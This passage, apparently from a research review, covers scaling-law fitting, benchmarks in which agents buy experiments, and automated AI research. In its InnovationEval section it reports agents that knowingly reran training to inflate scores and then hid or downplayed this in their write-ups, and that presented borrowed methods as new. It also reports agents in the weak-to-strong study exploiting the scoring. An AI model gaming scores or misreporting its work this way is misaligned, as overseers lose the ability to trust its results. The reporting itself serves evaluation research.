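The usual fitting program compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and adds up the errors, using a penalty that keeps a few odd runs from dominating. It then adjusts the constants until the total stops falling. Because the search can get stuck at a poor solution, Hoffmann and colleagues ran it from each of 4,500 combinations of starting constants and kept the best result.

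Even so, Hoffmann and colleagues' fit was wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found that its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The program averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the result so small that the search stopped too early. The same fault produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval for the exponent of $N_{\text{opt}}$, from 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the published graph and got an interval more than forty times as wide, though the advice to scale model size and data equally still held.

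### Why small runs can mislead

A perfect fit to small runs can still give a bad prediction. Suppose $x$ is the compute of a training run, relative to the smallest run, and $y$ is its loss. One candidate law has a floor of 2, below which the loss can never fall, and the other has none:

| $x$ | No floor: $3x^{-0.079}$ | Floor: $2 + x^{-0.301}$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
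| 3.2 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.09 | 2.25 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.74 | 2.13 | 0.39 |

Between $x = 1$ and $x = 10$, the two laws differ by at most about 0.03. Refitting the law without a floor by changing its 3 to 2.982 brings it within 0.02 of the other at all three small runs, but it would still predict 1.73 at $x = 1{,}000$.

One run at $x = 100$ would distinguish the laws, since they differ there by 0.16. But it would use 100 units of compute, while the three small runs together use about 14. If $x$ were the number of parameters and the training text grew in proportion, the run would use 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest one.

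The larger run also shows where the floor is. If the loss goes from 3.0 to 2.5 to 2.25 as $x$ goes from 1 to 10 to 100, each drop is half the previous one. The remaining drops will add up to 0.25, which puts the floor at 2.0. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses this kind of subtraction to find starting values for a fit, because fitting several power laws to a narrow range of small runs magnifies the noise. In the example, an error of 0.02 in the middle run's loss moves the estimated floor from 2.0 to 1.9 if the runs are at 1, 10 and 100, but to 1.4 if they are at 1, 3.2 and 10.

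Zhao and Ren's method had an average error of 5.9% on held-out models from Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The three budget allocations in the earlier table differ in predicted loss by only about 1%, so a law that predicts loss roughly correctly can still be of little use for choosing between them.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured this ambiguity in four published sets of training runs. For each set, they applied the standard fitting method, then looked for other constants that fit the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of this came from poor optimization, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But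 in an artificial example, two fits both within 1% of the lowest possible error still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

They propose reporting the range of predictions from all the good fits. A program divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates the lowest error that any fit in each box could have. It discards the boxes where this error is too high and splits the rest, until it can guarantee that no nearly optimal fit predicts a value outside the range.

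Scaling laws can extrapolate far beyond the small runs they are fitted to when those runs are thorough. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to particle-physics models in 136 combinations of size and compute, using the best run for each combination after trying several learning rates and seeds. The law predicted, to within 0.66%, the losses of five models with up to 113 times as much compute.

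The early part of a large run can also improve forecasts of its loss. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) forecast the loss of a public language model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026, while it was still in training. They gave TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting values in tables, the records of four smaller runs and the first 3.8% of the large one. Over the next 14 measurements, its average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the project's own scaling law, which used only the four smaller runs. With only those four runs, TabPFN did worse than the law, with an error of 0.079. The 14 measurements ended when training was 15% complete, so they don't test the forecast of the final loss.

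### Choosing runs when the formula is known

The cost of small runs adds up, and fitting and checking a scaling law can take millions of dollars. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, wrote an algorithm called SL² that decides which runs to buy when someone has already supplied the formula. After each purchase it refits the formula from many starting points and keeps several plausible sets of constants. For each run it could still buy, it estimates how much the result would reduce $V$, the uncertainty of the prediction at the target scale. It then buys the run with the highest score:

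$$S(x) = \frac{\Delta V(x)}{c(x)^{0.4}}$$

where $\Delta V(x)$ is the expected reduction and $c(x)$ is the cost of the run.

In the example with and without a floor, if the noise is large compared with the difference between the two predictions, $\Delta V$ is roughly proportional to the square of that difference. The run at $x = 100$ then scores $0.165^2/100^{0.4} \approx 0.0043$, and the run at $x = 3.2$ scores $0.032^2/3.2^{0.4} \approx 0.0006$, so SL² would choose the run at $x = 100$. If it divided by $x$ instead of $x^{0.4}$, the run at $x = 3.2$ would score slightly higher.

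To measure how well a law extrapolates, Li and colleagues used $R^2$ on held-out expensive runs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the measured result of run $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the law's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average of the measured results. A perfect law scores 1. Suppose three held-out models have losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. A law that predicts 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 has squared errors adding up to 0.02. Always guessing the average, 2.2, would give 0.08, so the law scores $1 - 0.02/0.08 = 0.75$. A law that is 0.4 too low on every model scores −5, and there is no limit to how negative a score can get.

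Li and colleagues tested SL² on eight tasks with a total of 65 formulas. With 10% of the full budget (50% on two tasks where the runs had similar costs), it matched or beat the five other methods on every task, and its scores averaged 0.79. Fitting only the cheaper half of the runs averaged 0.32, and fitting only the more expensive half averaged 0.61. On one task, predicting loss from learning rate and batch size, SL² scored only 0.22, though this was higher than the 0.04 from fitting all the data. When a formula is slightly wrong, additional cheap runs can make the fit less accurate in the region that matters. SL² is less reliable when the formula is badly wrong.

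### Agents that have to buy their data

An agent that studies a new kind of model has no formula to start from. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, SLDBench, in which agents received the results of finished experiments in eight scenarios and had to find a law that extrapolated. A system called SLDAgent started from a power law and searched for better formulas and better fitting programs at the same time. Its laws extrapolated better than established human ones on those tasks, but the agents did not have to choose or run the experiments themselves.

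For the new benchmark, released in October 2026, Meng and colleagues collected 127 scenarios from public training records. These covered language models, models that combine images and text, and models of proteins, among others. In 60 scenarios there were enough experiments, at sufficiently different prices, for buying decisions to matter. The team kept the 30 on which a standard power-law fit scored no higher than 0.8. Each of these tasks has a version that supplies all the data and a version in which the agent has to buy it:

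1. The agent reads a catalogue that lists the settings and price of every available experiment, but not the results. The price is usually the compute that the original training run used.
2. It buys a batch of experiments and sees their recorded results.
3. It fits a law, and either buys more or stops. It has no spending limit, but its instructions say that the benchmark will report the cost alongside the accuracy.
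4. It submits the law as a program. A separate verifier tests the program on hidden experiments at a larger scale than any in the catalogue.

An agent had one hour and no internet access. Eight models, each in a command-line harness, attempted every task three times in each version, which makes 720 runs per version:

| Model | Median $R^2$, all data supplied | Median $R^2$, data bought | Failed runs, data bought | Median share of full cost |
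|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 22% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 33% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 0.540 | 21% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 29% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 0.398 | 34% | 5.4% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 40% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 38% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 36% | 17.6% |

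With all the data, the models scored almost the same, and all of them beat the standard power law, which scored 0.455. When they had to buy data, their median scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and their squared errors were typically 1.5 to 4.7 times as large, depending on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from first place to seventh.

Scores seem to have fallen because of the data agents chose not to buy, rather than because of the buying process. In the 67 runs where the agent bought the entire catalogue, it scored about as well as in the matching runs where the data was free. This is not a controlled comparison, because the agents chose when to buy everything.

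The drop also came largely from complete failures. The share of runs that scored zero or below, or produced no valid score, rose from 11.4% to 31.7%. The same model often succeeded and failed on the same task. On 43% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above zero in some attempts and below zero in others. Keeping the best of three attempts at each task would have given DeepSeek V4 Pro a median of 0.758, slightly higher than its best-of-three result with all the data supplied. In practice, nobody can select attempts this way, because doing so requires the hidden results that the law is supposed to predict.

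### What the agents bought

Most agents ran cheap experiments first and more expensive ones later. Models that spent less generally had a larger rise in failures. But Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest median score while spending 4% of the full cost, and Hy4-Preview had one of the lowest while spending 3.4%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash spent almost the same median share, and their median scores were 0.555 and 0.235, respectively.

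The order of purchases may explain some of Opus 5.5's success. It typically bought only 21.5% of the experiments in a catalogue, a smaller share than any other model, while Hy4-Preview bought 40.4%. But Opus 5.5's last batch came from higher in the price range than any other model's. On a scale from 0 (the cheapest experiment in a group) to 1 (the most expensive), its median last batch was at 0.61, compared with 0.37 for Hy4-Preview. Opus 5.5 apparently used cheap runs to estimate the curve roughly, then bought a few large ones to check it, much as one run at $x = 100$ would settle the question of the floor.

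Buying cheap experiments can also leave out whole combinations of settings. In a task about batch size and learning rate, Hy4-Preview bought 51 experiments, 30 of them with a batch size of 2, but none that combined a batch size of 64 or 128 with a learning rate of 0.0001. The hidden test included both combinations, and Hy4-Preview's law scored −83.3. Broad coverage does not guarantee a high ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol spent the most and sampled every group in every run, but came fourth.

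### Task T22

A failure on a task called T22 shows how selecting experiments that use little compute can go wrong. The data come from a comparison of 11 image-model architectures, each trained with two methods, CLIP and MaMMUT, which makes 22 groups. The law has to predict a trained model's error, between 0 and 1, in dividing photographs into labeled regions. The catalogue contains 173 experiments, and the largest uses about 15,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The 58 hidden experiments use up to 3.07 billion training examples, while no experiment in the catalogue uses more than 0.64 billion.

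In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro bought all eight experiments in each of four cheap groups and used them to work out the shape of the curve. It bought only the two smallest experiments in each of 14 other groups, and three to six in the remaining four. It then submitted

$$\hat y_g = E_g + A_g D^{-0.05}$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples and each group $g$ has its own $E_g$ and $A_g$. All the groups share the exponent 0.05. The 78 purchases cost 4.4% of the full price, and the law scored −10.8.

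| Group | Experiments bought | Most examples in a purchase | Typical error on hidden runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, CLIP | 6 of 8 | 64 million | 0.008 |
| ViT-S-32, CLIP | 8 of 8 | 307 million | 0.024 |
| ViT-B-14, MaMMUT | 2 of 8 | 3 million | 0.010 |
| ViT-B-32, MaMMUT | 2 of 8 | 3 million | 0.283 |
| ViT-B-16, MaMMUT | 2 of 8 | 3 million | 0.287 |

The 14 groups with two experiments each produced 96.4% of the total squared error. With the exponent fixed, two experiments are just enough to determine $E_g$ and $A_g$, but they cannot show whether the formula fits the group. They are also close together compared with the range of the extrapolation. $D^{-0.05}$ falls by 0.021 between 1.28 million and 3.07 million examples, and by another 0.138 between 3.07 million and 3.07 billion. Extrapolating from the first range to the second multiplies any error in the difference between the two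 results by 6.5, so an error of 0.02 becomes 0.13.

Meng and colleagues conclude that the agent had enough data but never tested its assumption that all groups share an exponent. A few larger experiments in the sparse groups could have tested this assumption.

### Simple buying rules

Meng and colleagues also tried four buying rules that ignore the results of earlier purchases, and fitted the standard power law to whatever each rule bought. Two of the rules take the groups in turn. One buys the cheapest remaining experiment in each group, and the other starts with the cheapest and the most expensive and then fills in the middle. These are the median $R^2$ scores over the 30 tasks:

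| Share of full cost | Cheapest first | Random | Cheapest in each group | Spread of prices in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.811 | −0.082 | −1.456 | −0.005 |
| 10% | 0.065 | 0.085 | −0.044 | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.272 | 0.360 | 0.138 | 0.323 |
| 100% | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Buying the cheapest experiments in every group was the worst rule at every budget below 100%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did something very similar in most of T22. At a 2% budget, random buying beat cheapest-first on 73% of tasks, and spreading purchases over the price range beat it on 77%. So for a fixed formula, seeing a wide range of scales within a group matters more than seeing every group.

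The four best agents scored higher than the power law did with the entire catalogue. This comparison favors the agents, because the benchmark contains only tasks on which that power law does badly, and the agents could choose a different formula for each one. It doesn't show that they are good at choosing experiments. Testing that would require giving an agent the data that a simple rule had selected within the same budget, and checking whether the agent's law was better or worse than the one it found with data it chose itself. SL² is a stronger baseline than any of the four rules, and an agent could supply the formulas that SL² needs. Meng and colleagues suggest a similar next step, in which agents choose experiments that distinguish between candidate laws.

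### What replaying old experiments leaves out

Replaying recorded results made the study practical. Two of the 14 data sources alone represent more than $10^{23}$ training operations, and agents could request their results repeatedly without any new training. But an agent could choose only from experiments that someone had already run, so if none of them separated two laws well, it could not design one that did. It also could not measure seed noise, because the team had merged experiments with identical settings into one record, and requesting the same record twice returned the same number.

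The compute figures for each measurement are also approximate. Some come from reported compute and others from estimates, and one task uses the number of parameters instead. When several measurements come from a single training run, each may include all the compute used up to that point, although a real researcher would do the run only once. The figures exclude the compute used to run the agent itself.

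Replay also skips the work of training the models properly. A scaling study needs good settings at every model size, and agents don't always check that they have them. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned settings on a small image classifier and reused them on a larger one. Several were wrong for the larger model, but the agent rechecked them only after a person prompted it. Human researchers have made a related mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the 2020 law's error to the use of a learning-rate schedule of the same length for every run. Losses measured partway through that schedule were higher than they would have been with a shorter one, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. An agent that took those runs from a catalogue couldn't repeat them with a better schedule.

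## Can agents invent methods and answer open research questions?

None of the agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun produced a fundamentally new method, though there may be little room for one in a contest that people have been working on for two years. Agents have a better chance on problems where existing methods are still weak. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents far outperformed two of the company's researchers on one such problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

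### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them on judgments that are sometimes wrong. Researchers imitate this situation with two language models. The smaller one, the weak teacher, labels some data, and the larger one, the strong student, learns from the labels. The student may copy the teacher's mistakes, or it may use what it already knows to do better. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured the student's success by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

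$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The gap runs from the teacher's own accuracy to the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels. If these are 60% and 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

In the experiment, the models had to decide which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best one recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

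The agents shared their findings on a forum, and each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, but still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. In preliminary tests, a fixed workflow also made the results worse because it led agents to start full training runs before testing an idea with little compute.

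Some of the methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate, and recovered 68%. Another examined how the student represented each example internally and kept mainly the examples whose labels matched those of similar examples. It recovered 75%. Wen and colleagues call the second method "alien", although its components are standard statistical tools. They had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

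People chose the problem, the data and the scoring metric, and Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the two researchers worked eight hours a day for a week, 112 hours in total, and tuned existing methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set worked more like a validation set.

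New data provide a better test of the agents' methods. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on math problems and 47% on coding problems, about twice as much on coding as the best human-tuned method. The second-best recovered 75% on math but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also applied a method that had scored 0.78 to the training of Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, where it gained only 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they carried the method over badly, and they tested only one. They also think the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

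Some agents also exploited the scoring. An agent could work out the correct label by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs instead of having the student judge whether they were correct. The team disqualified these entries, but no one on it had predicted the tricks.

### Ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the test to ten faults of language models, such as deception, flattery and a tendency to reveal private information. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to develop methods of reducing it. Each method was a program that trained a small open model for about 30 minutes.

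The score was again the share of a gap that the method closed, this time the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the team combined their scores with a geometric mean, which meant an agent couldn't succeed by improving only one. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 20%, while closing 50% on one and nothing on the other would score zero.

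For all ten faults, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained model in almost all simulated conversations where another language model tried to provoke the fault.

The team also asked 28 experienced alignment researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was partly due to luck because it was the best of about 150 scored methods. On three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero because it either failed to improve all the benchmarks or damaged the model's general abilities.

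A second comparison avoids most of these problems. Thirty groups of agents started from a researcher's idea and thirty chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. On problems with a clear score, the agents didn't seem to need human help choosing a direction.

The agents mostly chose published methods, though. On flattery, 98% of the methods followed one earlier technique, in which the model learns from its own answers to neutral versions of a question. Chen and colleagues then ran agents that could use only ideas a language model judged to be novel. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas were rated 36 and 41, respectively. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery.

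The methods may also have had worse side effects than the headline results suggest. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Within about 60 hours, that version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing this score, so the 65% probably overstates how well the training worked.

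### Rediscovering a published method

In both Anthropic studies, the agents improved on fairly weak starting points. Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder goal in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* In their test, InnovationEval, an agent must develop a new method of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's general training on text. The agent starts from a strong existing method and aims to match the improvement achieved in a recent human paper with SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

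GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and excluding improvement from reruns, it achieved 15%. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

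Both agents reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until some scored better by luck. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all. Both also described their methods at length as if they were new, and barely acknowledged the existing work that their reasoning had drawn on.

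By the time Owen and Bye finished their report, newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It didn't mention where the method came from, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, and Fable 5 also fell short when the team gave it the paper's text. These agents already had the idea, so generating ideas can't have been their only difficulty.

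InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, and the standard is high because that paper was a published success. Many human projects with the same budget would also fail to produce a method as good as SDPO. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If that limit applied here, it may also have weakened Fable 5's result, though the same model came first in the speedrun.

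### The AI Scientist and peer review

InnovationEval still gave agents a score to improve, but a system for open-ended research has to turn a question into experiments and then persuade someone that the results answer it. The first AI Scientist (Lu et al., 2024) followed a fixed sequence from an idea to a reviewed paper. The second version (2025) searched a tree of experiments instead and no longer needed a human-written code template for each topic.

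The company behind it, Sakana AI, sent three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers scored one above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, far more than a main conference does, and people had chosen the most promising papers to submit. In the same year, a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a language-research conference. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

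An acceptance like this shows that a system can sometimes produce a paper that passes for competent research. It is weak evidence of how often the system can do so, or of whether the findings are right. Reviewers have a few hours, needn't check every detail, and disagree widely about the same papers. Developers can also easily generate many papers to submit. If a mediocre paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, someone who submits three has a 66% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana AI disclosed all three of its submissions, but another developer could report only the acceptances.

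Replacing human reviewers with a language model makes it possible to score every paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that 39 papers by Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 5.45 from an automated reviewer, between the averages for human papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). The result is hard to interpret because the scores of Claude Code's papers had a standard deviation of 0.70, nearly three times the gap between the rejected and accepted averages.

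Sakana AI's latest version tries to make the research itself more reliable. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describe a process with four main stages:

1. A person writes a short research brief. Agents turn it into a starting program, a score for comparing versions, and a separate final test on different data. Another agent checks that the test fits the question.
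2. Several agents investigate in parallel. In each cycle, one agent writes a hypothesis that could turn out false, with a checklist of what a proper test requires. It may not run anything itself. A second agent carries out the experiments, and the results go into a shared memory.
3. Agents compare the best program with the original and run ablations to find out which changes mattered.
4. A writing agent links each claim in the paper to the result that supports it, and an independent agent looks for claims that go beyond the evidence.

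The second stage still ranks programs by a single number, so the system handles an open question by writing itself a task with a fixed metric. Its answer can only be as good as that metric. The separate final test helps prevent overfitting to the metric, but it doesn't help if the metric fails to measure what the question is about.

A development version of the system helped people write a paper on training neural networks without backpropagation. It was the only paper they submitted, and ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted it. The system did parts of the research, and people made limited edits and checked the work, so the acceptance is evidence about what they did together. Working on its own, the system developed an optimizer that matched or beat CMA-ES on five of seven simulated control tasks it had not trained on.

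### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, had researchers who had written unpublished papers grade the agents' work, because they wanted judges who knew the question better than conference reviewers do. In these "shadow evaluations", the judges gave no hints about promising approaches, and the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training.

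One question was how far a language model's "personas" can be described and controlled. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that TabPFN, the model for predicting values in tables, was given to work from. Each Opus 4.8 agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own use of the model, and a separate budget for GPUs. It could delegate work to other agents and request reviews from several AI tools.

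The human authors graded the results as follows:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. The agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. After a few failed attempts to detect changed data from TabPFN's internal workings, one agent concluded that no internal signal was useful for this. The reviewer called this reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

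From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which the agents failed:

- They misjudged the standard for publishable research and presented weak negative results as findings.
- When reviews exposed a flaw in the design, they added caveats or made smaller claims instead of designing a better experiment.
- They didn't go back and start over. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The TabPFN agent gave up six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again.
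- They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of the $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection from its own reviewer.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and only one agent used the paid review it had been given.

The AI reviews pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later raised. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed serious and minor faults together, and the agents gave them similar weight. These results may mean models are better at recognizing poor research than at doing good research. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

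The team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. This agent did better by using a real dataset in which the data had changed, but it again tested its ideas too weakly and contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for writing the paper.

Some of the project's leaders are known for thinking that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon, and they say this could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. The papers' authors assigned the grades, and they might prefer their own approach. To limit these biases, the team published the reviews and the logs for one of the papers, and surveyed twelve coauthors before sharing the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question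 about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which was too pessimistic.

The coauthors still disagree about the cause of the failures. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or a tendency to get locked into an early belief. The design may also have encouraged weak negative results, because it required the agent to write a paper and gave it no way to report failure.

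### Letting the agent choose the question

In the shadow evaluations, people supplied a good question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had the agent come up with the question too. The agent, running GPT-6.1 Sol, lists recent technologies, works out what each newly makes possible, and looks for people in other fields who could use it. It has to write at least twelve questions and check each for common faults, such as an answer that follows from the definitions. A second model criticizes the best five, and the agent picks one, runs the study and writes a paper. A third model reruns the analysis and reviews the draft.

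Small changes in the instructions had large effects on the topics agents chose. In the first of 13 development runs, with no field specified, the agent chose a classical probability problem and finished in 12 minutes. When Fujimura set the field to computer science, one agent proposed many questions about storage and caching, apparently because its instructions had mentioned limits on storage and computing time. With the field removed and one sentence about societal problems added, 14 of the next 15 questions were about subjects such as food, health and the environment. Other instructions also changed between these runs, so the comparison is informal.

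Fujimura then held the instructions fixed and reported five consecutive runs, including any bad ones. All five produced a finished paper on an ordinary laptop with no human advice on the research. AI reviewers that read only the papers judged them at or near workshop level. Workshop level is a low standard, and no human expert graded the papers. In the shadow evaluations, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. The five research questions were about applying new technology to societal problems, so the runs also don't show whether an agent can choose an important question about machine learning.

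How good an idea sounds is an unreliable sign of its quality. Fujimura cites a study in which people rated language models' ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, but the advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

### Why did the results differ so much?

Model differences can't explain the contrast between the Anthropic and Princeton results. The agents that beat 28 researchers' ideas and the agents whose papers the experts rejected both ran Claude Opus 4.8, and the weak-to-strong agents ran an older model.

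The most obvious difference is the score, which lets an agent measure every attempt, so it doesn't have to know in advance which idea will work. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas cheaply may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. In the shadow evaluations, the agent could learn from a rejection that its paper was bad, but not which change would help.

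But the agents in InnovationEval had a score and still failed. One reason may be the amount of compute each attempt needed. In the weak-to-strong study, a training run took less than two hours on a small model, and Chen and colleagues' agents needed only half an hour. Post-training experiments are usually slower, so a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours may not have allowed nearly as many attempts. The agents also had to improve on a strong baseline, which fewer ideas can do. A score is probably most useful when attempts need little compute and current methods leave plenty of room for improvement.

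Poor judgment also played a part in the shadow evaluations, but newer models may have improved on this. In Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, the model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes all the code. This removes differences in programming skill. The test has eight unpublished machine learning problems with automatic scores, and 24 human experts worked on them under the same conditions, at least two on each. The main measure is

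$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where $C(s)$ is the computing time needed to reach score $s$, and $s$ is the lower of the two final scores. If the best expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Fable 5.1's was about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. Since December 2025, the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved mainly at reaching a given result with fewer or cheaper experiments.

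These results count against the view that agents can only make up for bad judgment with volume. They don't show whether an agent can judge when a question has been answered, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that are easy to verify and gave the model a validation score after each submission, help that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked.

The harness could also explain some of the difference. The repeat in Codex makes it less likely that a fault in OpenClaw, the harness for the main shadow evaluations, caused the failures, but it was a single run with less preparation. The team also had Fable 5 redesign OpenClaw's setup after the pilot runs, with little success. The weak-to-strong study suggests a remedy that these runs didn't test. In that study, nine agents started in different directions and read each other's results, so one agent's early commitment to a bad idea didn't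 decide the whole project. Each shadow evaluation had one lead agent, which could start helpers but rarely used them to start over.

Newer models may also do better on open-ended questions. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Opus 4.8 scored 158 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra for first place in October. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since then.

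Models have already become better at learning from practice, which Kirgis and colleagues had identified as a weakness. They cited an experiment in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to improve at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even with notes on what they had learned. Ou found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 improved substantially over ten games. However, research gives less frequent and less definite feedback than a game. Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the organization expects of its employees. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, all of which already have successors.

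## When can the results of automated research be trusted?

The agents in InnovationEval knowingly inflated their scores by rerunning training until a run scored well by chance. A search can also produce false gains unintentionally, because when scores are noisy, a loop that keeps the best-scoring changes will keep some that do nothing.

### How many gains does chance produce?

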